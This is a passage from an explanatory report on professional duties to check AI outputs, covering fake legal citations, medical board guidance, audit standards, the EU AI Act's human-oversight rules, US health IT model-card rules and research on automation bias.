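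Delay may explain some of it. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, yet the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, more than 200 older decisions were added after 2025, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. The database also omits any invented case that nobody noticed or that a judge handled without a written decision.

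The totals overstate how often professionals do this. Most of the decisions concern people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of 100 entries as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers and law firms. The entries include suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

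### Why courts are severe about a citation

Checking whether a case exists is quick and can be free. At a minute per citation, checking all 25 in the draft brief would take a lawyer less than half an hour. The barrister in *Ayinde* complained that she had poor access to textbooks and subscription databases, but the judges gave this little weight, since she could have searched the National Archives' website or visited the library of her Inn, the barristers' body to which she belonged. Free Law Project, the American charity for which Hicks writes, also offers free tools for checking citations.

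The check is also conclusive, because a lawyer who has opened the judgment knows that it exists and can see whether it contains the quotation. Nobody who looked up the five cases in *Ayinde* could reasonably have been mistaken about whether they existed. Deciding whether a case supports the lawyer's argument takes longer and may involve some judgement, but clients pay her to read cases well.

As a result, a fake case in a filed document is close to proof that nobody looked it up, and a judge who finds one hardly needs to ask how careful the lawyer was. But a radiologist may miss a bleed after skimming the scan or after studying it carefully, so the board can't tell from the error alone whether the radiologist was negligent.

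The omission also burdens other people. In *Ayinde* the council's solicitor searched for five cases that did not exist, instructed a barrister to search as well and wrote two letters about them. Judge Castel similarly complained in *Mata* that fake opinions waste the time of opponents and courts. Judges cannot look up everything that lawyers tell them and still get through their cases, so they need to be able to take a lawyer's word that an authority is real.

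A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the risk by telling the AI tool not to answer when it was unsure and by asking it about the weaknesses of their case. The High Court did not think those instructions reduced the risk materially, and wanted lawyers to check the tool's answers against an authoritative source instead.

### Doctors

The law expects a doctor to meet the standard of care, which is the conduct of a reasonably competent doctor in the circumstances. The main American guidance on how AI affects that standard is the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The policy is non-binding, but as a commentary at JD Supra points out, doctors have reason to heed it because the federation's member boards license and discipline them.

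The policy makes the doctor responsible for how she responds to a recommendation. If she follows it, she should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. If she departs from it, she should record why. Law360 reports that the federation considers it a violation of professional duty to apply no human judgement to an AI output. According to the summary in *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare*, a doctor should also understand the tool's design, training data and outputs well enough to assess its reliability, and she bears more responsibility when the tool carries more risk or does something closer to practising medicine.

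The physician could meet these expectations without being able to read the flagged scan. She would use the hospital's evidence about the detector, examine the man and find out which blood thinner he takes. Since the flag alone would not be enough reason to call the neurosurgeon, she could add that the man has fallen, that his medicine makes a bleed dangerous and that flags at this hospital are usually right about head injuries.

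Later statements from regulators mostly repeat the point about responsibility and add that patients should be told about the use of AI. The New Mexico Medical Board's *NMMB AI Policy statement* (2025) holds doctors responsible for the care they provide and requires them to be transparent with patients about their use of AI. A Texas statute, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell the patient and to review the records the AI creates. In Britain, the General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the care they provide.

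All of this assumes that a doctor reviews the recommendation before it affects the patient. The federation has announced a working group to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB, 2026). The 2024 policy's requirement that doctors explain their decisions does not obviously apply to these tools, because a doctor may not have made a decision.

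Medical regulators cannot require a check as simple as a visit to the law library, because for many diagnoses the best available check is another doctor's opinion, and doctors disagree. The two neuroradiologists in the Danish study almost always agreed, but that is close to the best case. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared 115 US pathologists' interpretations of breast biopsies with an expert panel's diagnoses. The pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a category of abnormal cells that are not cancer. If an AI system reports atypia and a pathologist disagrees, a third opinion may decide how the patient is treated without establishing which of them was right.

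Treatment can also remove the evidence needed to check a recommendation. If the premature baby with the sepsis warning gets antibiotics and stays well, nobody will know whether the warning was right. In other cases the check itself, such as a biopsy, carries risks.

A medical board therefore can't treat every wrong diagnosis as proof of carelessness, and has to judge what the doctor did with the information she had. This is fairer to doctors than a rule about outcomes, but it also gives them less certainty. A lawyer who has read her 25 cases knows that she has checked her citations. A doctor who has examined the patient, looked at the record and asked a colleague might still wonder whether a reasonable doctor would have ordered one more test. (What courts and juries make of such cases belongs to malpractice law.)

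### Auditors and consultants

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatement. The standards require "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, because nobody could inspect every transaction. Auditors are used to acting on incomplete checks, and their rules focus on whether they have gathered enough suitable evidence.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance works through a hypothetical AI tool and explains what firms should document about such tools. It adds no requirements to the auditing standards, but the auditor must still be able to show why the tool suited the task and what evidence its output provides. The international standard on managing the quality of an audit makes the partner in charge responsible for directing, supervising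 and reviewing the work. It also lists automation bias among the biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism.

Suppose a company records two million accounting entries in a year and a tool flags 500 of them as suspicious. The auditor can trace all 500 to invoices and contracts, but she can't do that for all the rest. If she draws 300 unflagged entries at random and finds nothing wrong with them, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged entries are wrong, which could still mean nearly 20,000 wrong entries. She needs other evidence as well, and it should come from somewhere other than the tool, such as bank confirmations or tests of the company's own controls.

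In a review published at the same time, the regulator found that the six largest audit firms had procedures for approving automated tools before use but were generally not measuring how the tools affected audit quality. An auditor at such a firm may know that her employer has approved a tool without knowing whether it has helped anyone find a misstatement.

Management consultants often need no licence, so their duties come mainly from their contract with the client and the ordinary law of negligence. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government, for about A$440,000, on a system that penalises people on welfare benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version,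 which disclosed the use of a language model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The firm maintained that the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

The errors were of the same kind as those in *Ayinde* and just as easy to catch. Deloitte's defence also resembles one the barrister offered, that the legal principles were sound and other authorities supported them. The High Court thought this missed the point entirely. A reader who sees that a report's sources are false can no longer use them to check its conclusions, even if the conclusions are right. The consultants did not face a judge with power over their right to work, and the consequences were limited to a partial refund and bad publicity.

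### Public officials

When a statute gives a decision to an official, the official must actually make it. English judges have for decades applied this principle to officials who followed a policy too rigidly or let somebody else decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could take the objection seriously, but by treating it as final he had handed over a decision that Parliament had given to him. A caseworker who refuses every claim with a high risk score could be challenged on the same ground.

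American courts have reached a similar position on risk scores in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, although the supplier kept its method secret. But the score could not be the determining factor, and the judge had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. American medical boards expect much the same of doctors, except that a judge must state the reasons in every case.

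Whether an official must exercise personal judgement depends on the statute. For many British benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a decision if an officer is responsible for its operation. An official who lets the computer decide in these cases does not breach a duty of personal judgement, because Parliament has authorised it. The person affected then has to rely on data protection law.

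Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee routinely approve the system's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

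The Court of Justice of the European Union took this further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision about her, because only the bank could refuse a loan.

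The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. On SCHUFA's view, the borrower would have had no remedy. Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, because it only produced the score, and the bank that made the decision would not have known how the agency arrived at it.

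The ruling concerned a private lender, but Article 22 applies to public bodies too, and the reasoning fits an official who receives a score from another agency. The ruling does not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". One test is whether the decision would have changed if the score had been different and everything else in the file had stayed the same. If it would have changed nearly every time, the score is determining the decisions. This is a better test than counting how often officials follow the score, because they may agree with an accurate score after examining each file properly.

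The UK is no longer bound by new rulings of that court and has written its own test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes scoring people. The Act permits solely automated decisions more freely than EU law does, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that makes a solely automated decision must tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

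Opening a review may not affect the household enough for the housing benefit caseworker's action to count as a significant decision, but stopping its help with rent clearly does. To be meaningfully involved in the decision to stop payments, she would need to read the evidence on income and rent, have the power to continue payments despite the score, and form a view she could defend without relying on the score.

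### Where the duties meet the working day

All of these professions require their members to have some understanding of a tool before relying on it, but not a complete one. They also expect professionals to check more when more is at stake and to be able to defend their decisions with their own reasons. They agree much less about disclosure. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) explains that the Florida rule doesn't require a lawyer to disclose every use of AI, because her certificate covers the citations, not how she found them. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must tell a client about AI use if the client asks or if the output will influence the client's important decisions. In Texas, patients are entitled to be told about diagnostic AI without having to ask.

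Lack of time may reduce the penalty but seldom removes the duty to check. The law centre in *Ayinde* was an overstretched charity with little public funding. The judges acknowledged this but said it arguably made professional standards even more important. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

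Lawyers can often protect themselves by citing fewer sources, but caseworkers cannot choose to have fewer claimants. An official with 80 files to finish in a seven-hour day has just over five minutes for each, which may be enough to read a score and a summary but not to consider all the relevant data. However conscientious she is, her role could then be too slight to count legally as human involvement. If so, the agency would be making solely automated decisions without having planned to, and would owe people the safeguards required for such decisions. A manager might find that argument more persuasive than a complaint about workload.

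An employer's order to use a tool need not conflict with professional duties. A hospital can require its radiologists to run every head scan through a detector, and they remain free to disagree with the result. The conflict begins when the employer also expects staff to accept the result, either by saying so or by setting targets they can meet only by accepting it. An official who obeys such an order risks making an unlawful decision, and a doctor who obeys it must still be able to give her own reason for the treatment. Under the ABA's model rules for American lawyers, a junior lawyer remains bound by the rules even when acting on instructions, though she is protected if she follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. That protection does not cover an instruction to file a brief citing a case that nobody has looked up, because whether a lawyer may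 do so is not an arguable question.

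## What makers and employers must tell the professional and arrange

The emergency physician is responsible for calling a neurosurgeon about a flagged scan, but other people hold most of the information she needs to decide well. The manufacturer knows which patients it tested the detector on. Her hospital can count how often the flags are right, and it decides how many patients she sees in a night. Several laws and standards are meant to make manufacturers and employers share what they know and give professionals the time and authority to use it. Europe has the most detailed rules, but they do not apply yet. The United States has a detailed rule for one kind of medical software and is about to drop it.

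### What the EU AI Act will require

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems classed as high-risk. These systems include AI that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits, and AI in products that already need outside safety approval, as most diagnostic software does. A score like the British housing benefit one would probably count as high-risk if an authority in a member state used it. The lawyer's drafting tool usually would not, because the Act's entry on legal research concerns tools for judges.

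The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's purpose, the accuracy users can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people and describe the input data the system needs. They must also explain the oversight measures and any maintenance and updates the system requires.

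A hospital would still have work to do before the physician could use these instructions. A provider could report sensitivity and specificity but leave the hospital to work out what share of flags will be correct among its own patients. The provider's figures may also not hold locally, as the Danish hospital's experience with RAPID ICH showed, but the hospital can test them against its own scans.

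Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

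- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The article requires someone to verify a particular output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. For a bleed detector or a benefits score, the provider must make checking possible, and the deployer and the professional decide how much to check.

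Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital would not be giving a junior doctor authority if it made her responsible for the detector but required a consultant's permission before she could ignore it. An agency that gave a caseworker 80 files a day would arguably not be supporting her. The Act doesn't specify how many hours of training or minutes per file are enough. Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

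### Later dates and missing standards

These articles do not bind anyone yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions on benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but it sets a separate deadline for those that public authorities use. A hospital that buys a detector in 2027 may therefore never be entitled to Article 13 instructions for it, although EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to describe a device's purpose, performance and limits.

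One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Under EU law, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, noted that they were still unpublished. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, named two relevant projects still in development in April 2025, a European framework on trustworthiness and an international document on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105). In October 2025 the European bodies put a draft on quality management,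 prEN 18286, out for public comment.

A product that follows a draft standard is not presumed to comply with the AI Act. If a supplier advertises that its product meets "the AI Act standard", the buyer can ask for the standard's number and its entry in the Official Journal.

### Medical software that a doctor can check for herself

Under American law, whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can review its reasoning. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, which frees its makers from the device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), a final guidance document, explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health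 professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The device rules apply to the bleed detector, however well it explains its results, because it analyses images. A program that applies a published guideline to a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic could be exempt from those rules. It would need to show the doctor which guideline it used, what it took from the record and what information was missing. The FDA also recommends a plain-language description of the program's logic, the data behind it and how the developer validated it.

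The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation before acting. An alert that recommends sepsis treatment within the hour might list every measurement behind it and still fall under the device rules. This is sensible, because an explanation can't protect the patient if the doctor has no time to read it.

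Under the guidance, the tool with the clearest explanations may be the one that no regulator has examined, which doctors may not expect. An opaque detector has usually been through some form of FDA review, which gives the doctor evidence she could not gather herself. Software that qualifies for the exclusion has not, because the law treats the doctor's own review as the safeguard. Hospitals should tell staff which of their tools the FDA has not reviewed, since a doctor who assumes that the FDA has checked a program is likely to check it less herself.

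The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In 2022, the agency generally treated such software as a device, partly because it was concerned about automation bias. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But the developer decides in advance when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one suggestion has no list to remind her of alternatives.

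### The American label for predictive tools

Many American hospitals get predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores, as part of their electronic record software. A federal office known as ONC, and for a time as ASTP/ONC, sets the rules for certifying that software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, so the rules affect nearly all hospitals. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had a certified system, according to ASTP/ONC's proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025).

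Under an earlier rule, HTI-1, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool since January 2025. The rule calls these facts "source attributes", and many people call the result a model card, meaning a short standard document that describes a model. The facts cover who built and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed in testing, and how it will be maintained. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the software also had to let selected users write or revise the entries, so a hospital could add its own findings. Developers had to publish information about how they managed the tools' risks.

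ONC finalised a new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. From 28 December, it removes both the label and the risk-management requirement, as ONC had planned. ONC dropped many of its other planned cuts, abolishing only 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

In the proposal, the office argued that most clinicians have neither the time nor the technical background to use the labels. It said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one entry, and it had found no published research showing that the labels helped hospitals choose better tools. When it adopted HTI-1, the office had predicted that better sepsis prediction alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that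 the expected benefits were not appearing. Developers had also complained that the rule covered them but not other companies selling similar AI. Evidence about the labels was only part of the office's case, which also cited executive orders against AI regulation.

That evidence is thin. The labels had been compulsory for less than a year when the office published its proposal, and many hospitals would not have chosen a new sepsis tool in that time. Nobody had to publish a record of who opened the labels, so we can infer little from the lack of public evidence about how many people did. The office supported its claim about clinicians by citing an April 2025 letter from the developers' trade association, written less than four months after the requirement began. The developers pay for producing the labels and had hardly any time to observe their use, though they may well be right that a doctor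 on a night shift does not read about training data.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, reports that a large majority of public comments on the label opposed removing it. Some commenters argued that the label's main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A purchasing committee could use it to compare products, and later to check whether a tool performed as the developer had promised. This is a good answer to the complaint about busy clinicians. Patients benefit when a hospital pharmacist reads a drug's full data sheet, even if the nurse who gives the drug never does.

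In the final rule, ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many of the tools inside record software fall outside FDA device review, so Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule will cover them. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination and to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race or sex, information they could have looked for on the label.

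The government estimates that HTI-5's changes will together save $1.55 billion by reducing developers' compliance and testing costs. Some of the work will move to hospitals. Under HTI-1, a developer described its sepsis tool once for all its customers. Now each hospital must ask for the same facts, and a small one may lack staff who know what to ask or the bargaining power to insist on an answer. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts, require them again with every update, and do their own monitoring of the tools. Hospitals could reduce the duplication by agreeing on a common contract clause.

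The essay also shows why buyers should know how a supplier makes its money. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, companies use AI to screen requests for approval of treatment, and part of their pay comes from the savings when requests are denied. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. A system that passes doubtful requests to a person may be working as intended, so this is not an error rate. But a reviewer who knew about the payments and these figures would have good reason not to treat the lack of an AI approval as advice to refuse.

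### Voluntary frameworks

An employer can also produce this information without a law requiring it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists results that an organisation should achieve under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, including who oversees the AI.

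The Map function is the most useful to a professional. It includes documenting the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output, and assessing whether its operators are proficient. Under Measure, the organisation tests the system in conditions like those where it will be used, and records how far the results might not apply to other settings. Manage includes monitoring the system in use and having a way to override it or switch it off. In July 2024, NIST added a companion document on generative AI, which covers risks including confident false statements and over-reliance. A law firm that followed it would already have had a procedure for dealing with invented citations.

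ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Its controls include giving users the documentation they need, defining the intended use, providing a way to report problems, and dividing responsibilities between suppliers and customers. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and suppliers often advertise the certificate. It is evidence that the supplier has procedures and follows them, but not that a particular product is accurate. A lawyer whose research tool comes from a certified company still has to read the cases it cites. The largest UK audit firms had a similar gap between approving their tools and measuring what the tools achieved.

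These frameworks are useful because they give staff something specific to request. A caseworker who says she doesn't trust a score may not persuade her manager. But if her agency has adopted the NIST framework, she can ask for the document that records the score's limits, and her manager will have to produce it or admit that nobody wrote it.

### Whether a warning about automation bias is enough

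All these rules assume that a well-informed person will catch the system's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier examine the weakest version of that assumption, the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as they know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't explain how a provider should produce this awareness, or why awareness would be enough.

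Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of those that should share it. Research links automation bias to the design of the screen and the information on it, and to tiredness, workload, training and the difficulty of the task. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the employer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 places the duty on the provider, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. A provider might add a paragraph about it to the manual and do nothing more, which would not make a radiologist any less tired at the end of a night shift.

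Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for reading the two articles together. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they think the provider must take measures that actually make the bias less likely. They also think the training and support in Article 26(2) should include whatever the employer can do to reduce the bias. This reading is plausible and would make workload a legal question as well as a management one. No court has had occasion to adopt it because the articles do not apply yet.

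A stronger duty could also lead people to rely on the system too little. The Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a provider worried about a fine might design warnings that encourage users to reject the system's output. The provider would be safer, but the hospital and its patients would be worse off. If the radiologists in the illustrative hospital ignored the detector's flags, they would not be distracted by 490 false ones, but 180 patients with bleeds would lose their place at the front of the queue.

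Enforcement would also be difficult. Suppose a radiologist misses a bleed on a scan that the software has cleared. She may have trusted the software too much, or the bleed may have been so faint that she would have missed it anyway, and no one can tell which from a single case. Proving overreliance would normally require many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the working conditions, including what the staff had been told and how quickly they made their decisions.

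Sometimes the provider's documents cannot settle what counts as a mistake. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring system treats it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but it would have passed if it had selected one more woman. The person overseeing the system might reasonably think that seven selections are too few to prove anything. EU discrimination law does not adopt the 80% threshold, so she has to judge for herself what the law requires.

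### Oversight that people cannot perform

Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms that governments use, and compared what they expect with the research on how people behave. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it in the wrong cases. (The experiments on this need a section of their own.)

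In Green's view, such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame rather than the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it. For example, a benefits agency might keep using a score that is usually wrong about the households it flags, and justify this by saying that a caseworker reviews each one. If she has five minutes for each file, her review does little to protect the household, but the agency can still use it as an excuse.

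Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification and evidence before it went ahead. Without evidence that the oversight works, an agency could not count the caseworker as a safeguard.

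Green's conclusion applies more to some jobs than to others. A radiologist can check a recommendation against the scan, and a lawyer can check one against a legal database. A child-protection worker given a two-year forecast has much less evidence to check it against, and telling her to oversee it does not give her more. His proposal might also hold algorithms to a higher standard than existing practice, since agencies rarely have evidence that their staff make good decisions without algorithms. The fairest test would measure how well staff decide with the tool and without it.

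### Testing whether the oversight works

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to find out whether an organisation meets the Act's oversight requirements. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers use the system and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every box while its staff approve whatever appears on the screen. A study tests the oversight itself, but it needs people who know how to run one, and its results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the software.

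A hospital could ask its radiologists to read a few hundred stored scans, including 40 that the software is known to have gotten wrong, and count how many of those errors they correct. If they corrected 36, the estimated correction rate would be 90%. With only 40 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%, so the hospital could detect a serious problem but could not distinguish a good arrangement from a very good one. Radiologists who know they are being studied may also read more carefully than they would on a night shift.

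Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a study when the checklist leaves doubts. That is reasonable for a small employer, but an easily passed checklist may not raise any doubts. It would be safer to base the decision to run a study on the possible harm. A hospital should test the oversight of a bleed detector even if the paperwork is perfect, while a checklist may be enough for software that sorts incoming post. The researchers also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always explain afterwards why its own was the best available. An employer can guard against this by writing down, before the study, what result would make it change the arrangement.

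### Questions to put to the documents

A professional rarely chooses the tool, but she can ask to see what her employer received with it. That may be instructions for use, a model card, a contract or a page on the supplier's website.

| Question | Where the answer should be | An answer to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Is my task the one the tool is for, and am I the intended user? | Instructions for use or model card | "Supports clinical decisions", with no task or patient group |
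| Who tested it, on which people, and who paid? | Model card or published study | Only the supplier's own tests, on people unlike mine |
| Of the cases it flags here, how many are real? Of those it clears, how many are not? | The employer's own figures | One figure for "accuracy" |
| Which cases does it often get wrong? | Instructions for use, plus the employer's record of errors | "No known limitations" |
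| What happens when information is missing or out of date? | Instructions for use | It gives a score anyway, without a warning |
| Which version do these figures describe? | Contract and update notices | An earlier version, or no version number |
| Has any regulator reviewed it? | The supplier or the employer's purchasing staff | A certificate for the company, offered as proof about the product |
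| May I reject its advice on my own authority, and do I have time to check it? | The employer's policy and staffing plan | Yes, but with a target for how often staff should agree |
| Has anyone tested whether people here catch its mistakes? | The employer's test results | A list of who attended the training |

No doctor can work through this table while a patient waits, so someone at the hospital should do it before the detector goes into use and summarize the answers in a few lines beside the flag on the screen. For the man of 70 who fell, they might read: "For head injuries at this hospital, about two in three flags are right. False flags are common after brain surgery. The software does not account for blood thinners. You may act on a flag or disregard it without asking anyone." The doctor could read that in fifteen seconds, and it would help her more than 31 attributes or a general warning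 about automation bias.

If the employer has no answers, the professional should treat the tool as untested, even if it comes with certificates. A lawyer can still use an untested research tool to suggest cases, because she will read each one before citing it. A caseworker has no equivalent way to check an untested score. She can ask for the missing figures in writing, and until they arrive she should decide each claim on the evidence in the file, without using the score.

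## How a recommendation changes the judgement of the person checking it

Professionals often see a recommendation before they have made up their own minds. Even when they are well informed, it can change where they look, how carefully they look and which answer they start from. In experiments, doctors have given up right answers for wrong ones after seeing a recommendation, and have also ignored recommendations that would have improved their work.

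### Why people accept a wrong recommendation

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, which were always accurate. Some participants also had a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended what to do. It was usually right, but sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong action. People with the computer missed more problems than people with only the gauges, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though the gauges contradicted them.

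*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, quotes psychologists' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. It also describes a study of heart tracings read by computer. Clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

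One likely cause is that accepting a recommendation often takes only a click, whereas rejecting it may mean working out a better answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, who had to say whether an AI had taken the right greenhouse gas figure from a table in a company report. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the errors. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them.

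Workers who had to enter a figure accepted more of the wrong recommendations but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups. The extra work seems to have discouraged both correct and mistaken objections. A caseworker who must justify in writing any departure from a score may likewise drop some good objections along with some bad ones.

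People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants worked alone at first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. Researchers commonly measure the influence of a recommendation as the share of the distance that a person moves towards it:

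weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI recommends 40% and she settles on 30%, she has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. The study used a slightly different version of this measure and found an average of 0.51. A weight near 0.5 can be reasonable, because averaging is a sensible way to combine two independent and equally accurate estimates. But participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was less accurate than their own, which is worrying even though they moved less in those cases.

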